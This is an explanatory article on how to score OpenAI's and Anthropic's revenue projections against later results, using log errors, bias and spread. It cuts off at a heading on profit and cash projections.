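# Checking AI companies' financial projections against the track record of such forecasts

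## What AI companies project and how a projection is scored

A financial projection is a company's own estimate of its revenue, profit or cash flow in a future period. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, show investors projections that reach up to five years ahead, and rely on them to raise money and sign contracts for computing capacity. In early December 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had ended November with a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion. That was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

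People who worry about the risks of advanced AI follow such figures because revenue, and the investment it attracts, pays for computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes a feedback loop: better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which goes into better models. A developer that grows faster than it planned can also move through this loop faster. One that falls short must still meet its spending commitments, so it may have to cut costs or release products sooner, and either could affect its safety work. Anthropic, for example, had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, by the time it updated its stock-market filing in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

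### Where projections come from and who gains from them

Few of these figures began as public statements. In September 2024, while raising $6.5 billion, OpenAI gave prospective investors a revenue projection of $11.6 billion for 2025. Isaac and Griffith (2024), in *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*, took the number from financial documents that The New York Times had reviewed. The Manila Times' *OpenAI sees $11.6-B revenue next year* (2024) attributed the same number to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors in the summer of 2025 also leaked, to the *Wall Street Journal*. Fortune (2025) relayed the main figures: $13 billion of sales that year, operating losses of roughly $74 billion in 2028, and meaningful profits by 2030.

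Executives also make their own remarks, mostly about the present. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's annual recurring revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. That figure is a run rate, and it is about 50% higher than the revenue in OpenAI's accounts for the year.

Everyone who handles a projection has a stake in its size. A company selling shares gains from a high one, since investors will pay more for each share. Managers who must later answer for the number have a reason to keep it low enough to beat, particularly in the year or two before a listing. Investors can benefit from either a high or a low number. The Manila Times reported that in OpenAI's 2024 funding round, the investment firm Thrive Capital obtained the right to invest another $1 billion the following year at the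 same valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal. A modest goal was worth money to Thrive, but if OpenAI reached it, the other shareholders would be selling Thrive more of the company at the old price.

A prospectus, the document a company files before it offers shares to the public, is the best source for what the company has earned. In the United States it seldom contains projections, for legal reasons. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act gives companies a "safe harbor" that partially protects them from lawsuits over forward-looking statements that turn out wrong, but it does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs). Yuchi Yao of the University of Oregon explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this gives issuers and their advisers strong reasons to leave out detailed forecasts.

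Companies that went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) shared forecasts much more freely than those that held initial public offerings. A SPAC is a shell company, listed on a stock exchange and holding little but cash, that takes a private business public by merging with it. The parties to these mergers relied on the safe harbor. During its 2021 merger, the electric car maker Polestar gave launch years for three future models, two of which fell behind schedule. Yao used a language model to analyze transcripts of 709 conference calls about SPAC mergers and found that about 12% of the sentences were forward-looking, most of them with specific dates, capacities or targets. In January 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, raised the legal risk of such statements, which narrowed the difference between SPAC mergers and initial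 public offerings. The older SPAC forecasts remain on the public record and are one of the few large collections of start-up projections that an outsider can score.

Without company forecasts, readers of a prospectus make their own, and these can differ widely. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated Anthropic's revenue for the following year at about $82 billion if the slowdown of the third quarter of 2026 continued, and at about $193 billion on the slowest of eight growth rates it measured from the filing. As a listed company since November 2026, Anthropic can use the safe harbor, so it may publish forecasts that outsiders would otherwise have to piece together from leaks.

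### What the figures measure

Recognised revenue is the amount a company books for a period under accounting rules, as it delivers what it has sold. If a customer pays $1,200 at the start of December for a year's subscription, about $100 belongs to December and the rest to the next eleven months. Anthropic recognised $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

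A run rate, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. No accounting rule fixes the period, which may be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company counts the money from active subscriptions and adds an estimate of customers' usage over a full year, which it extrapolates from their recent activity. If so, OpenAI's run rate is partly a forecast.

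When a company is growing fast, its run rate runs well ahead of its revenue. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor g over a year, the run rate at the end of that year exceeds the year's revenue by a factor of

g × ln(g) ÷ (g − 1).

This ratio is 1.09 for a mature business with 20% growth, a gap most readers could ignore, and 1.65 for a company that triples in size. Actual growth is less steady than the formula assumes, but the gaps are about this size. According to You and Bye, Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion and recognised $4.585 billion in revenue for the year, a ratio of nearly 2.

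Revenue also depends on how a company books sales made through cloud platforms such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider that keeps $30, the developer records $100 of revenue and $30 of expense under gross booking, or $70 of revenue under net booking. If running the model costs the developer $60, the profit is $10 either way, but the profit margin is 10% under gross booking and 14% under net.

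Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic books the full price of sales through partners, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. The correct method depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale, with control over the customer relationship and responsibility for delivering the product, or an agent of the platform. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances estimated that booking only its own share would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. The choice of method therefore explained only a small part of the gap between Anthropic's $65 billion run rate and OpenAI's $40 billion in the summer of 2026.

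Profit has more variants than revenue. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Adjusted operating income leaves out costs that the company chooses to exclude, usually pay in shares. Nolan found that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million, yet reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%. That margin implies an adjusted profit of about $2.6 billion, so the exclusions came to roughly $3 billion. Of this, $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, and most of the rest was pay in shares. One argument for excluding such items is that no cash leaves the company, but shares given to employees dilute the other owners. A projection of adjusted profit is hard to interpret without knowing which costs it excludes.

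Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in. It determines how long the company's money lasts, and it can differ from accounting losses by tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Rijo. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI, by contrast, burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of about $4.3 billion, as Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI’s First Half Results* from disclosures to shareholders.

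### The outside view and calibration

One way to judge a projection is to check whether its assumed subscriber numbers, prices and costs are plausible. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that this natural approach leaves out the most useful evidence, which is how similar plans have turned out. They proposed a five-step correction. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past cases, finds out how their results were distributed, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and judges how well such intuitions have predicted results in the past. The forecaster then moves the estimate towards the class average, going further if those intuitions have predicted poorly. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called reasoning from the details of the case the inside view, and reasoning from the class the outside view.

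Kahneman's favourite illustration came from a textbook project he worked on in Israel. Each team member estimated that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had been as optimistic as the others, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team took eight years to finish the book. Planners of public works later turned this kind of comparison into a routine called reference class forecasting.

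An AI developer may have no comparable class, which is a good reason to try several classes and see whether the answer changes, but a weaker reason to use none. You and Bye write that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. A sample of ordinary software start-ups may therefore be a poor guide to them. But the textbook team also had grounds to think itself unusual, and so did most of the companies whose forecasts later failed. People who draw up a projection rarely picture what could go wrong in as much detail as they picture the plan.

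The outside view should yield a range with probabilities attached, and such ranges are tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time and about 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% ranges. The test needs many forecasts, because with only ten, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see six or fewer outcomes inside their 80% ranges about one time in eight. Besides being calibrated, a range must be narrow enough to be informative, since one from $1 billion to $1 trillion would nearly always contain the outcome but would help nobody. A company's projection is usually a single number with no probability, so calibration does not apply to it directly, but one can measure how far and in which direction such numbers tend to miss and build a range from that.

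### How to score a projection

Before looking up the result, the scorer records the projection's metric, vintage, horizon and case. The metric is the exact quantity projected, for example recognised revenue for a calendar year with cloud sales booked net. The vintage is the date the company made the projection.

A projection's horizon is the time between the date it was made and the period it covers. It matters because errors accumulate. The September 2024 documents estimated OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion when only three months of the year remained, and the accounts later showed $3.7 billion. That accuracy tells us little about how accurate forecasts for 2028 will be. Most of the AI developers' projections that anyone can check looked about a year ahead, but the figures that justify their spending on computing are for three to five years ahead.

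The case is the scenario a number belongs to. Companies often prepare a base case and an optimistic case, and they should expect to miss the optimistic one more than half the time. If a leaked figure isn't labeled with a case, the scorer should record its case as unknown and keep the figure separate from labeled ones.

The score is the log error:

log error = ln(actual ÷ projected).

The score is zero for a perfect projection, negative for a shortfall and positive for an overshoot. Small scores are close to the percentage difference from plan, but larger ones diverge from it. For example, a result 20% below plan scores −0.22 rather than −0.20.

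The logarithm has two advantages over a plain percentage. First, misses by the same factor get scores of the same size in either direction. A company that earns double its projection scores +0.69 and one that earns half scores −0.69, whereas the percentages would be +100% and −50%, which average to a false overshoot of 25%. Second, log errors add up over time. If a company's log growth falls short of its plan by 0.12 a year for five years, the total error is −0.60, and revenue ends at 55% of the projection. The formula does not work for profit or cash flow, which can be negative, so those need a different measure.

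For example, one projection put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $11.6 billion. The metric is recognised revenue for the calendar year, the vintage is September 2024 and the horizon is about a year. Nobody reported which case the figure came from. Actual revenue was $13.07 billion, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which draws on audited financial documents that the Financial Times also verified. The log error is ln(13.07 ÷ 11.6) = +0.12, meaning that revenue was about 13% higher than projected.

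That score can be judged against a forecast of no growth, which would have scored +1.26 because OpenAI had $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024. The company's projection was too low, but it captured about nine tenths of the growth, measured in logarithms.

A single score is weak evidence. With several, the scorer should report the average error, or bias, separately from the spread, which is the standard deviation of the errors around that average, because the two need different remedies. If a company's three projections each scored −0.30, its bias is −0.30 and its spread is zero, and an investor could simply multiply its next projection by 0.74. If another company's projections scored +0.50, 0 and −0.50, its bias is zero but its spread is 0.50. A range around its next projection would have to run from about 0.6 to 1.65 times the stated figure just to cover one standard deviation on each side.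 A single accuracy figure that combined bias and spread would hide which kind of error a company makes.

### How scoring goes wrong

The most common error is to compare a run rate with a projection of revenue. Knobloch's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* reported the run rate Friar announced, more than $20 billion, as annual revenue. A scorer who compared that figure with the projection of $11.6 billion would get +0.54 instead of +0.12 and conclude that OpenAI had beaten its plan by 72%. A mismatch between gross and net booking has a smaller effect. At Anthropic it would shift the score by 0.06 to 0.11, but the top of that range is still nearly as large as OpenAI's entire forecast error of 0.12.

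Revised projections cause a quieter distortion. OpenAI raised its figure for 2025 as the year went on. Quartz relayed a Bloomberg report in March 2025 that the company now expected $12.7 billion, and by the summer its investor documents had $13 billion. The later the vintage, the better the score:

| Projection made | Projected revenue for 2025 | Log error against $13.07 billion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
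| September 2024 | $11.6 billion | +0.12 | Isaac and Griffith |
| March 2025 | $12.7 billion | +0.03 | Quartz |
| Summer 2025 | $13 billion | +0.01 | Fortune |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. By the summer OpenAI had already booked about a third of the year's revenue. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, wrote that revenue had beaten the company's own target. It did, by either 13% or half a per cent, depending on the target. Using only the latest projection hides an overshoot when a company revises upward, as OpenAI did, and a shortfall when a company cuts its projection during a bad year. Keeping every version of a projection, instead of overwriting old figures, guards against both problems.

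Reported results can also change. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the information in a preliminary prospectus is incomplete and may change. In late October 2026, Mowshowitz cited press figures for Anthropic's third quarter of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The amended filing a few days later gave $17 billion and 15%. The revenue difference is trivial, but anyone who scored a margin projection against the press figure would have been off by four percentage points.

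Leaks are also a biased sample. A number leaked during a funding round has often come through someone who wants the round to succeed, and a company may keep embarrassing projections private until it has replaced them. The bias does not always favour the company. OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron obtained, showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion for 2025, a figure the company is unlikely to have chosen to publicise. A scorer cannot correct for this bias by calculation, so the best available course is to list every reported projection, including those with no result yet, and to note who supplied each one and when.

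Ten log errors from OpenAI and Anthropic provide less evidence than ten independent errors would, because they come from two companies in one market over a few years and are probably correlated. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, n errors carry about as much information on the bias as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten errors and a correlation of 0.6, that is equivalent to fewer than two independent errors.

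The true correlation is unknown. Shared surges in demand raise it by making both companies' older projections too low. The combined run rate of the two rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, and You and Bye suggest that one cause may have been coding agents (programs that write software with little supervision) becoming good enough around the end of 2025. Competition reduces the correlation, since a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic lowers one company's score and raises the other's. Several vintages for the same year are even more closely correlated because they share a single result, so the three rows in the table are one observation of how 2025 turned out.

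## Checking revenue projections against results at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded its projection, and its 2026 revenue will almost certainly exceed the 2026 projection it made in 2025. However, it missed several of its targets during 2026, most recently in November. Anthropic is far ahead of the pace needed to meet its one reported long-range projection, though its growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026.

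### OpenAI's results for 2025

OpenAI's September 2024 projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 scored +0.12. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, a leading investor in OpenAI, made a stronger claim on a podcast in late October 2025, saying that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). The known figures for 2025 are consistent with his claim, but they cover only a small part of what OpenAI had projected, and its plans for 2028 or 2030 could not yet have failed. Nadella also gave no numbers, and Microsoft benefits when other investors value OpenAI highly.

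The host of the same podcast asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that." Revenue for the year was only half a per cent higher than $13 billion, so his answer was accurate only if he meant the run rate. According to The Daily Upside, Friar had told CNBC much the same in September.

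Reports in February 2026 disagreed widely about how far OpenAI's revenue had exceeded projections. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that revenue of $13 billion had beaten a projection of $10 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on internal documents obtained by The Information, put the margin at $100 million. The smaller margin is consistent with the $13 billion projection from the summer of 2025. That projection was about $300 million above the previous one, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*, and this increase matches the $12.7 billion projected in March 2025.

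The $10 billion figure would score +0.27, more than twice as much as any other projection for 2025. It may come from an earlier plan or a cautious scenario, but Reuters' source, who spoke while OpenAI was raising money, did not say when the projection was made or what scenario it described. The averages below therefore exclude it.

### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue projection for 2026 hardly changed in a year. In March 2025 it was $29.4 billion, according to the same Bloomberg reporting that gave $12.7 billion for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Revenue Guidance*, an entry on a reference site that uses a language model to check its claims, records that in the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI expected revenue to grow by a factor of 2.3 in 2026, which gives about $30 billion. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that the projection was still $30 billion.

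The year is not over, and OpenAI has not published its accounts, but enough figures have leaked for an estimate. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That was almost three times the revenue of a year earlier, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) added. The other quarters follow approximately:

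| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $6.0 billion | midway between the last quarter of 2025 (about $5.3 billion) and the second quarter of 2026 |
| Second | about $6.7 billion | the third quarter was nearly 50% higher |
| Third | $10 billion | the company's figure for investors |
| Fourth | about $12.5 billion | a run rate of $50 billion for the whole quarter |
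| Year | about $35.2 billion | sum |

On this estimate, 2026 revenue will be 20% above the March 2025 projection (a log error of +0.18) and 17% above the February 2026 projection of $30 billion (a log error of +0.16). The first-quarter figure is the least certain, but it hardly affects the direction of the error. The other three quarters add up to $29.2 billion, so OpenAI needed only $0.2 billion in the first quarter to reach the older projection. Fourth-quarter revenue could also be lower than estimated, because OpenAI's run rate includes a projection of customers' usage. If it only equals the third quarter's $10 billion, the year's total will be $32.7 billion, still 11% above the March 2025 projection.

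OpenAI beat these projections because its growth slowed less than it had planned for. Revenue grew by a factor of 3.5 in 2025. The company planned for a factor of 2.3 in 2026 and is on course for about 2.7. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that the company's run rate had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year between the end of 2023 and August 2025. Applying that rate to 2025 revenue, with no slowdown, gives about $42 billion for 2026, a log error of −0.17. That projection is too high by almost the same factor as the company's plan was too low.

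### The shortfall of November 2026

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below internal expectations, so OpenAI must have been expecting about $62 billion, and the shortfall scores −0.22. Reaching that level would have required growth of 25% in two months. At the third quarter's pace, the run rate would have grown by about 31% over the same time, so OpenAI had set its target by assuming that most of the pace of a very good quarter would last.

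People familiar with OpenAI gave two main reasons for the miss. Forlini reported that one was the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, which several early testers criticised in public. One tester still preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised OpenAI's feature for operating a computer. The other, which Landymore relayed, was that existing customers had not increased their spending. Forlini also pointed to competition from a new Google model, from Amazon's first open model and from Anthropic among business customers. These explanations overlap, since a customer who dislikes a new model has little reason to buy more and can easily try a rival's.

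OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that the run rate of its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. It also pointed to its cybersecurity products and said it was in the very early stages of realising the technology's economic potential. It did not give a different figure for November. The doubling is consistent with the shortfall because it happened before the two flat months.

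Quarterly revenue can also rise while the run rate is flat. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion corresponds to an average run rate of $40 billion, but the run rate had reached $50 billion by the end of September. If it stays there, fourth-quarter revenue will be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI could announce a record quarter in early 2027 even though sales stopped growing in September. In November, investors learned of the strong third quarter after the run rate had been flat for over a month.

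### A change of method that looks like a collapse

To a reader comparing the November figure with September's news reports, revenue would have appeared to fall sharply. In September, several outlets had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that this number came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's gross booking method, because investors wanted a like-for-like comparison. Under OpenAI's usual method, the figure was $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* traced the lower figure to documents that OpenAI shared with its financial backers and dated it to the end of September.

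Comparing $50 billion in November with $70 billion in September gives a fall of 29%, or a log error of −0.34, although sales had not fallen. The accounting method also matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Restating Anthropic's sales by OpenAI's method would lower them by an estimated 6% to 10%, but restating OpenAI's by Anthropic's method raised them by 40%. Both can be true if OpenAI receives only a small share of what its partners sell while Anthropic keeps most of the price. Someone scoring an OpenAI projection without knowing which method it used cannot tell a large overshoot from a shortfall.

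### Earlier misses in 2026

In April, before the November shortfall, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed the story and also reported that OpenAI had missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. The Decoder's February report had put the number at 910 million, about 9% below the goal. A second Decoder article, *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, described the sales misses as a failure to meet first-quarter revenue goals.

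According to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, Friar had told other company leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement and said they agreed on buying as much computing power as possible. The statement addressed their alleged disagreement but not the sales figures. A few days later, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), Friar said OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level" but declined to claim that it had hit every target.

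Nobody reported how far OpenAI fell short of the monthly targets, so the misses cannot be scored. They still count as evidence, because leaving them out would make the company's short-range record look better than it was. Monthly targets also differ in purpose from annual projections, since managers often set them high to motivate a sales team. A company can miss several and still reach its plan for the year.

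### Missing the newest target and beating an older one

Both Friar's remark and the reports of missed targets can be correct because a company that revises its plans upward has more than one plan to be measured against. The log error against an old projection is the sum of two parts:

ln(actual ÷ old) = ln(actual ÷ new) + ln(new ÷ old).

If OpenAI had met its internal expectation for November and kept growing at the same rate in December, its revenue would have been about $14.9 billion in the fourth quarter and about $37.6 billion for the year. In logarithms, that annual figure is 0.25 above the March 2025 projection, and the estimated result of $35.2 billion is 0.07 below the $37.6 billion. Subtracting 0.07 from 0.25 gives OpenAI's score of +0.18 against the March 2025 projection. The November run rate was 20% below the internal expectation, but the estimated annual revenue was only 6% below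 the $37.6 billion because most of the year had passed before the shortfall began.

An investor or supplier who signed a contract in 2025 relied on that year's projections, which OpenAI has so far exceeded. Comparing results with the newest target shows more about how well managers understand current demand and about the revenue they assumed in their latest spending decisions. Against that target, OpenAI's managers were too optimistic, at least in early 2026 and again in the autumn. If they raised spending in line with the higher target, beating the older plan will not cover the added spending.

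### OpenAI's projections for 2027 to 2030

None of OpenAI's longer projections has come due, but reports show how the company has revised them. In 2024 it expected $100 billion in revenue in 2029, sources told the New York Times. During 2025 it reportedly raised that figure to $125 billion and then to $145 billion. For 2030, it expected about $200 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to Fortune, and more than $280 billion three months later, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). A column in The Information gave the exact figure as $284 billion.

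| Projection made | Year projected | Projected revenue | Result | Log error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to summer 2025 | 2025 | $11.6 billion, rising to $13 billion | $13.07 billion | +0.12, falling to +0.01 | Isaac and Griffith; Fortune |
| March 2025 | 2026 | $29.4 billion | about $35.2 billion (estimate) | +0.18 | Bloomberg |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2026 | about $30 billion | about $35.2 billion (estimate) | +0.16 | Longterm Wiki |
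| February 2026 | 2026 | $30 billion | about $35.2 billion (estimate) | +0.16 | The Decoder |
| February 2026 | 2027 | about $62 billion | not yet due | – | The Decoder |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2028 | $100 billion | not yet due | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | 2029 | $100 billion | not yet due | – | Ma |
| 2025 | 2029 | $125 billion, then $145 billion | not yet due | – | press reports |
| Autumn 2025 | 2030 | about $200 billion | not yet due | – | Fortune |
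| February 2026 | 2030 | more than $280 billion | not yet due | – | Ghaffary |

The Information reported that OpenAI's revision of February 2026 raised its total revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27%, but the increase was very uneven. The forecast for 2026 stayed at $30 billion, and the one for 2027 rose only about 4% above the level that the earlier growth rates implied, while the one for 2030 rose by about 40%. Better sales in early 2026 can hardly explain this pattern, since they would have raised the forecasts for the nearest years too, and OpenAI was missing monthly targets at about that time. The extra revenue must therefore come from business that OpenAI does not yet have.

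Some of that business is new. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and projected $2.4 billion from them that year, $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030. If the $284 billion includes advertising, more than a third of it comes from ads. OpenAI also projects that sales to businesses, excluding direct access to its models through programming interfaces (APIs), will grow from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion, doubling every year for five years. It expects another $15 billion from hardware and other new products. Projections for new businesses have no sales record behind them, so an overshoot in subscriptions during 2025 is little evidence that OpenAI will meet them.

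OpenAI had already been shifting forecast revenue between product lines. When it raised its total forecast for 2025 during that year, it cut its forecast for API sales by $5 billion over five years and its forecast for tools based on AI agents by $26 billion, according to EMARKETER. Within months, coding agents were driving the fastest growth in the industry, most of it at Anthropic. A total can turn out roughly right even if the forecasts for its parts are badly wrong, because the errors partly cancel. That helped OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 and may help again, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the company foresaw where its revenue would come from.

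In his column in The Information, Martin Peers advised OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range forecasts and doubted that anyone could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously. The investor Jim Chanos suggested that the numbers might be "just guesses." The objection is fair when a forecast is a single number with no range. But OpenAI and its suppliers are making commitments that last until 2030, and those commitments are based on some estimate of that year's revenue, whether or not OpenAI discloses it. If it discloses the forecast, outsiders can at least check the early years against results.

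Altman's remarks on the podcast should stay out of the table. When the host mentioned revenue of more than $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman interjected, "How about '27?" Three months later, OpenAI projected about $62 billion for 2027. To reach even that from a run rate of $50 billion at the start of 2027, OpenAI would have to increase its run rate by about half during the year. If the run rate stays flat, revenue for the year will be $50 billion and the log error about −0.22.

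### Anthropic

Anthropic's results are better documented than its projections. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) cites the company's prospectus as showing revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, bringing the total for the first nine months to $33.3 billion, more than seven times the total for 2025.

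| Projection made | Period projected | Projected revenue | Result | Log error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter ahead | Second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | +0.06 | press reports; result from Tully |
| 2025 | 2028 | $70 billion | not yet due | – | press reports |

Anthropic's second-quarter projection was 6% too low. That is half of OpenAI's error for 2025, but over a much shorter horizon. Anthropic's projection looks better when compared with a forecast of no growth. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, so a forecast that it would stay there would have scored +0.90. Anthropic's managers foresaw more than nine tenths of the rise, measured in logarithms.

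The projection for 2028 already looks too low. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic reached roughly the projected rate of sales about two years early. The projection can't be scored yet, because revenue could fall before 2028 and the company could lose customers to a better or cheaper rival. The prospectus shows some of the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, noted that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one of average size would cut revenue by about 5%. Nearly half of the revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Between 5% and 7% came from customers who the company later found were violating its usage policies.

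Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, too. Revenue rose by 147% from the first quarter to the second and by about 45% from the second to the third, according to figures in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Using the amended filing's third-quarter figure of $17 billion raises the second rate to 47%. Percentage growth often falls because a company has become larger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue, $5.4 billion in the third quarter after $6.9 billion in the second. If the slower quarterly rate lasted a year, revenue would still more than quadruple.

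Extending the second quarter's growth would have produced a forecast of $28.6 billion for the third quarter and a score of −0.52. OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake when it set its target for November. Growth in a single exceptional quarter is a poor guide even to growth in the next quarter, which is a reason to distrust projections made soon after one, including upward revisions.

The two companies' combined results suggest that some of each company's projection error comes from customers moving between them, and that a projection for both together would miss by less. OpenAI missed its targets in early 2026 while Anthropic's sales were surging. In the third quarter OpenAI recovered with new models and large price cuts, as The Straits Times reported, while Anthropic slowed. By the estimates above, OpenAI's quarterly growth rose from about 12% to nearly 50% and Anthropic's fell from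 147% to 47%, while the growth of their combined revenue changed much less, from about 71% to 48%. The combined figures are approximate because they mix two accounting methods.

Other developers can add little to this record so far. According to You and Bye, every other company that mainly develops AI models, including the French developer Mistral and xAI before its acquisition by SpaceX, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. The record covers the two developers whose sales have grown most, and the press rarely quotes old projections from companies that fail to grow. The average error for all AI developers would probably be lower.

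### Bias and spread by horizon

The table groups the scores by the time from each projection to the middle of the period it covers. Each group includes only one projection per result, to avoid counting the same result several times. The grouping is based on the assumption that OpenAI set its November target no more than six months in advance.

| Horizon | Log errors | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
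| Up to six months | OpenAI 2025: +0.03; OpenAI 2026: +0.16; Anthropic, second quarter of 2026: +0.06; OpenAI, November 2026 run rate: −0.22 | +0.01 | 0.16 |
| About a year | OpenAI 2025: +0.12; OpenAI 2026: +0.18 | +0.15 | 0.04 |
| Two years or more | none | unknown | unknown |

The bias at short horizons is near zero because overshoots and one large shortfall average out, and it would be negative if OpenAI's missed monthly targets of early 2026 could be included. About a year ahead, both errors are positive and close together. This small spread is almost certainly luck, since errors normally grow with the horizon, but the spread is 0.04 at a year and 0.16 at less than six months.

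Even taken at face value, two errors support only a wide range. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution, an 80% range for the next year-ahead error would run from −0.01 to +0.31, or from 1% below plan to 36% above it. But both errors come from one company during one boom, so they are not independent. If their correlation is 0.6, they carry about as much information as 1.25 independent errors. They suggest only that OpenAI's year-ahead projections were somewhat too low in 2025 and 2026, when demand for AI was growing unusually fast. It is unclear whether the projections will also be too low in a year of weaker demand, and the question is pressing because of the flat run rate at the end of 2026.

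None of the projections in either company's table that looked two or more years ahead can be checked yet. The first checks will be possible in early 2029, when the accounts for 2028 can be compared with OpenAI's projection of $100 billion and Anthropic's of $70 billion. OpenAI's oldest long-range projection, made in 2024, was $100 billion for 2029, and it can be checked in early 2030. The projections for 2030 can be checked in early 2031.

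## Checking profit and cash projections

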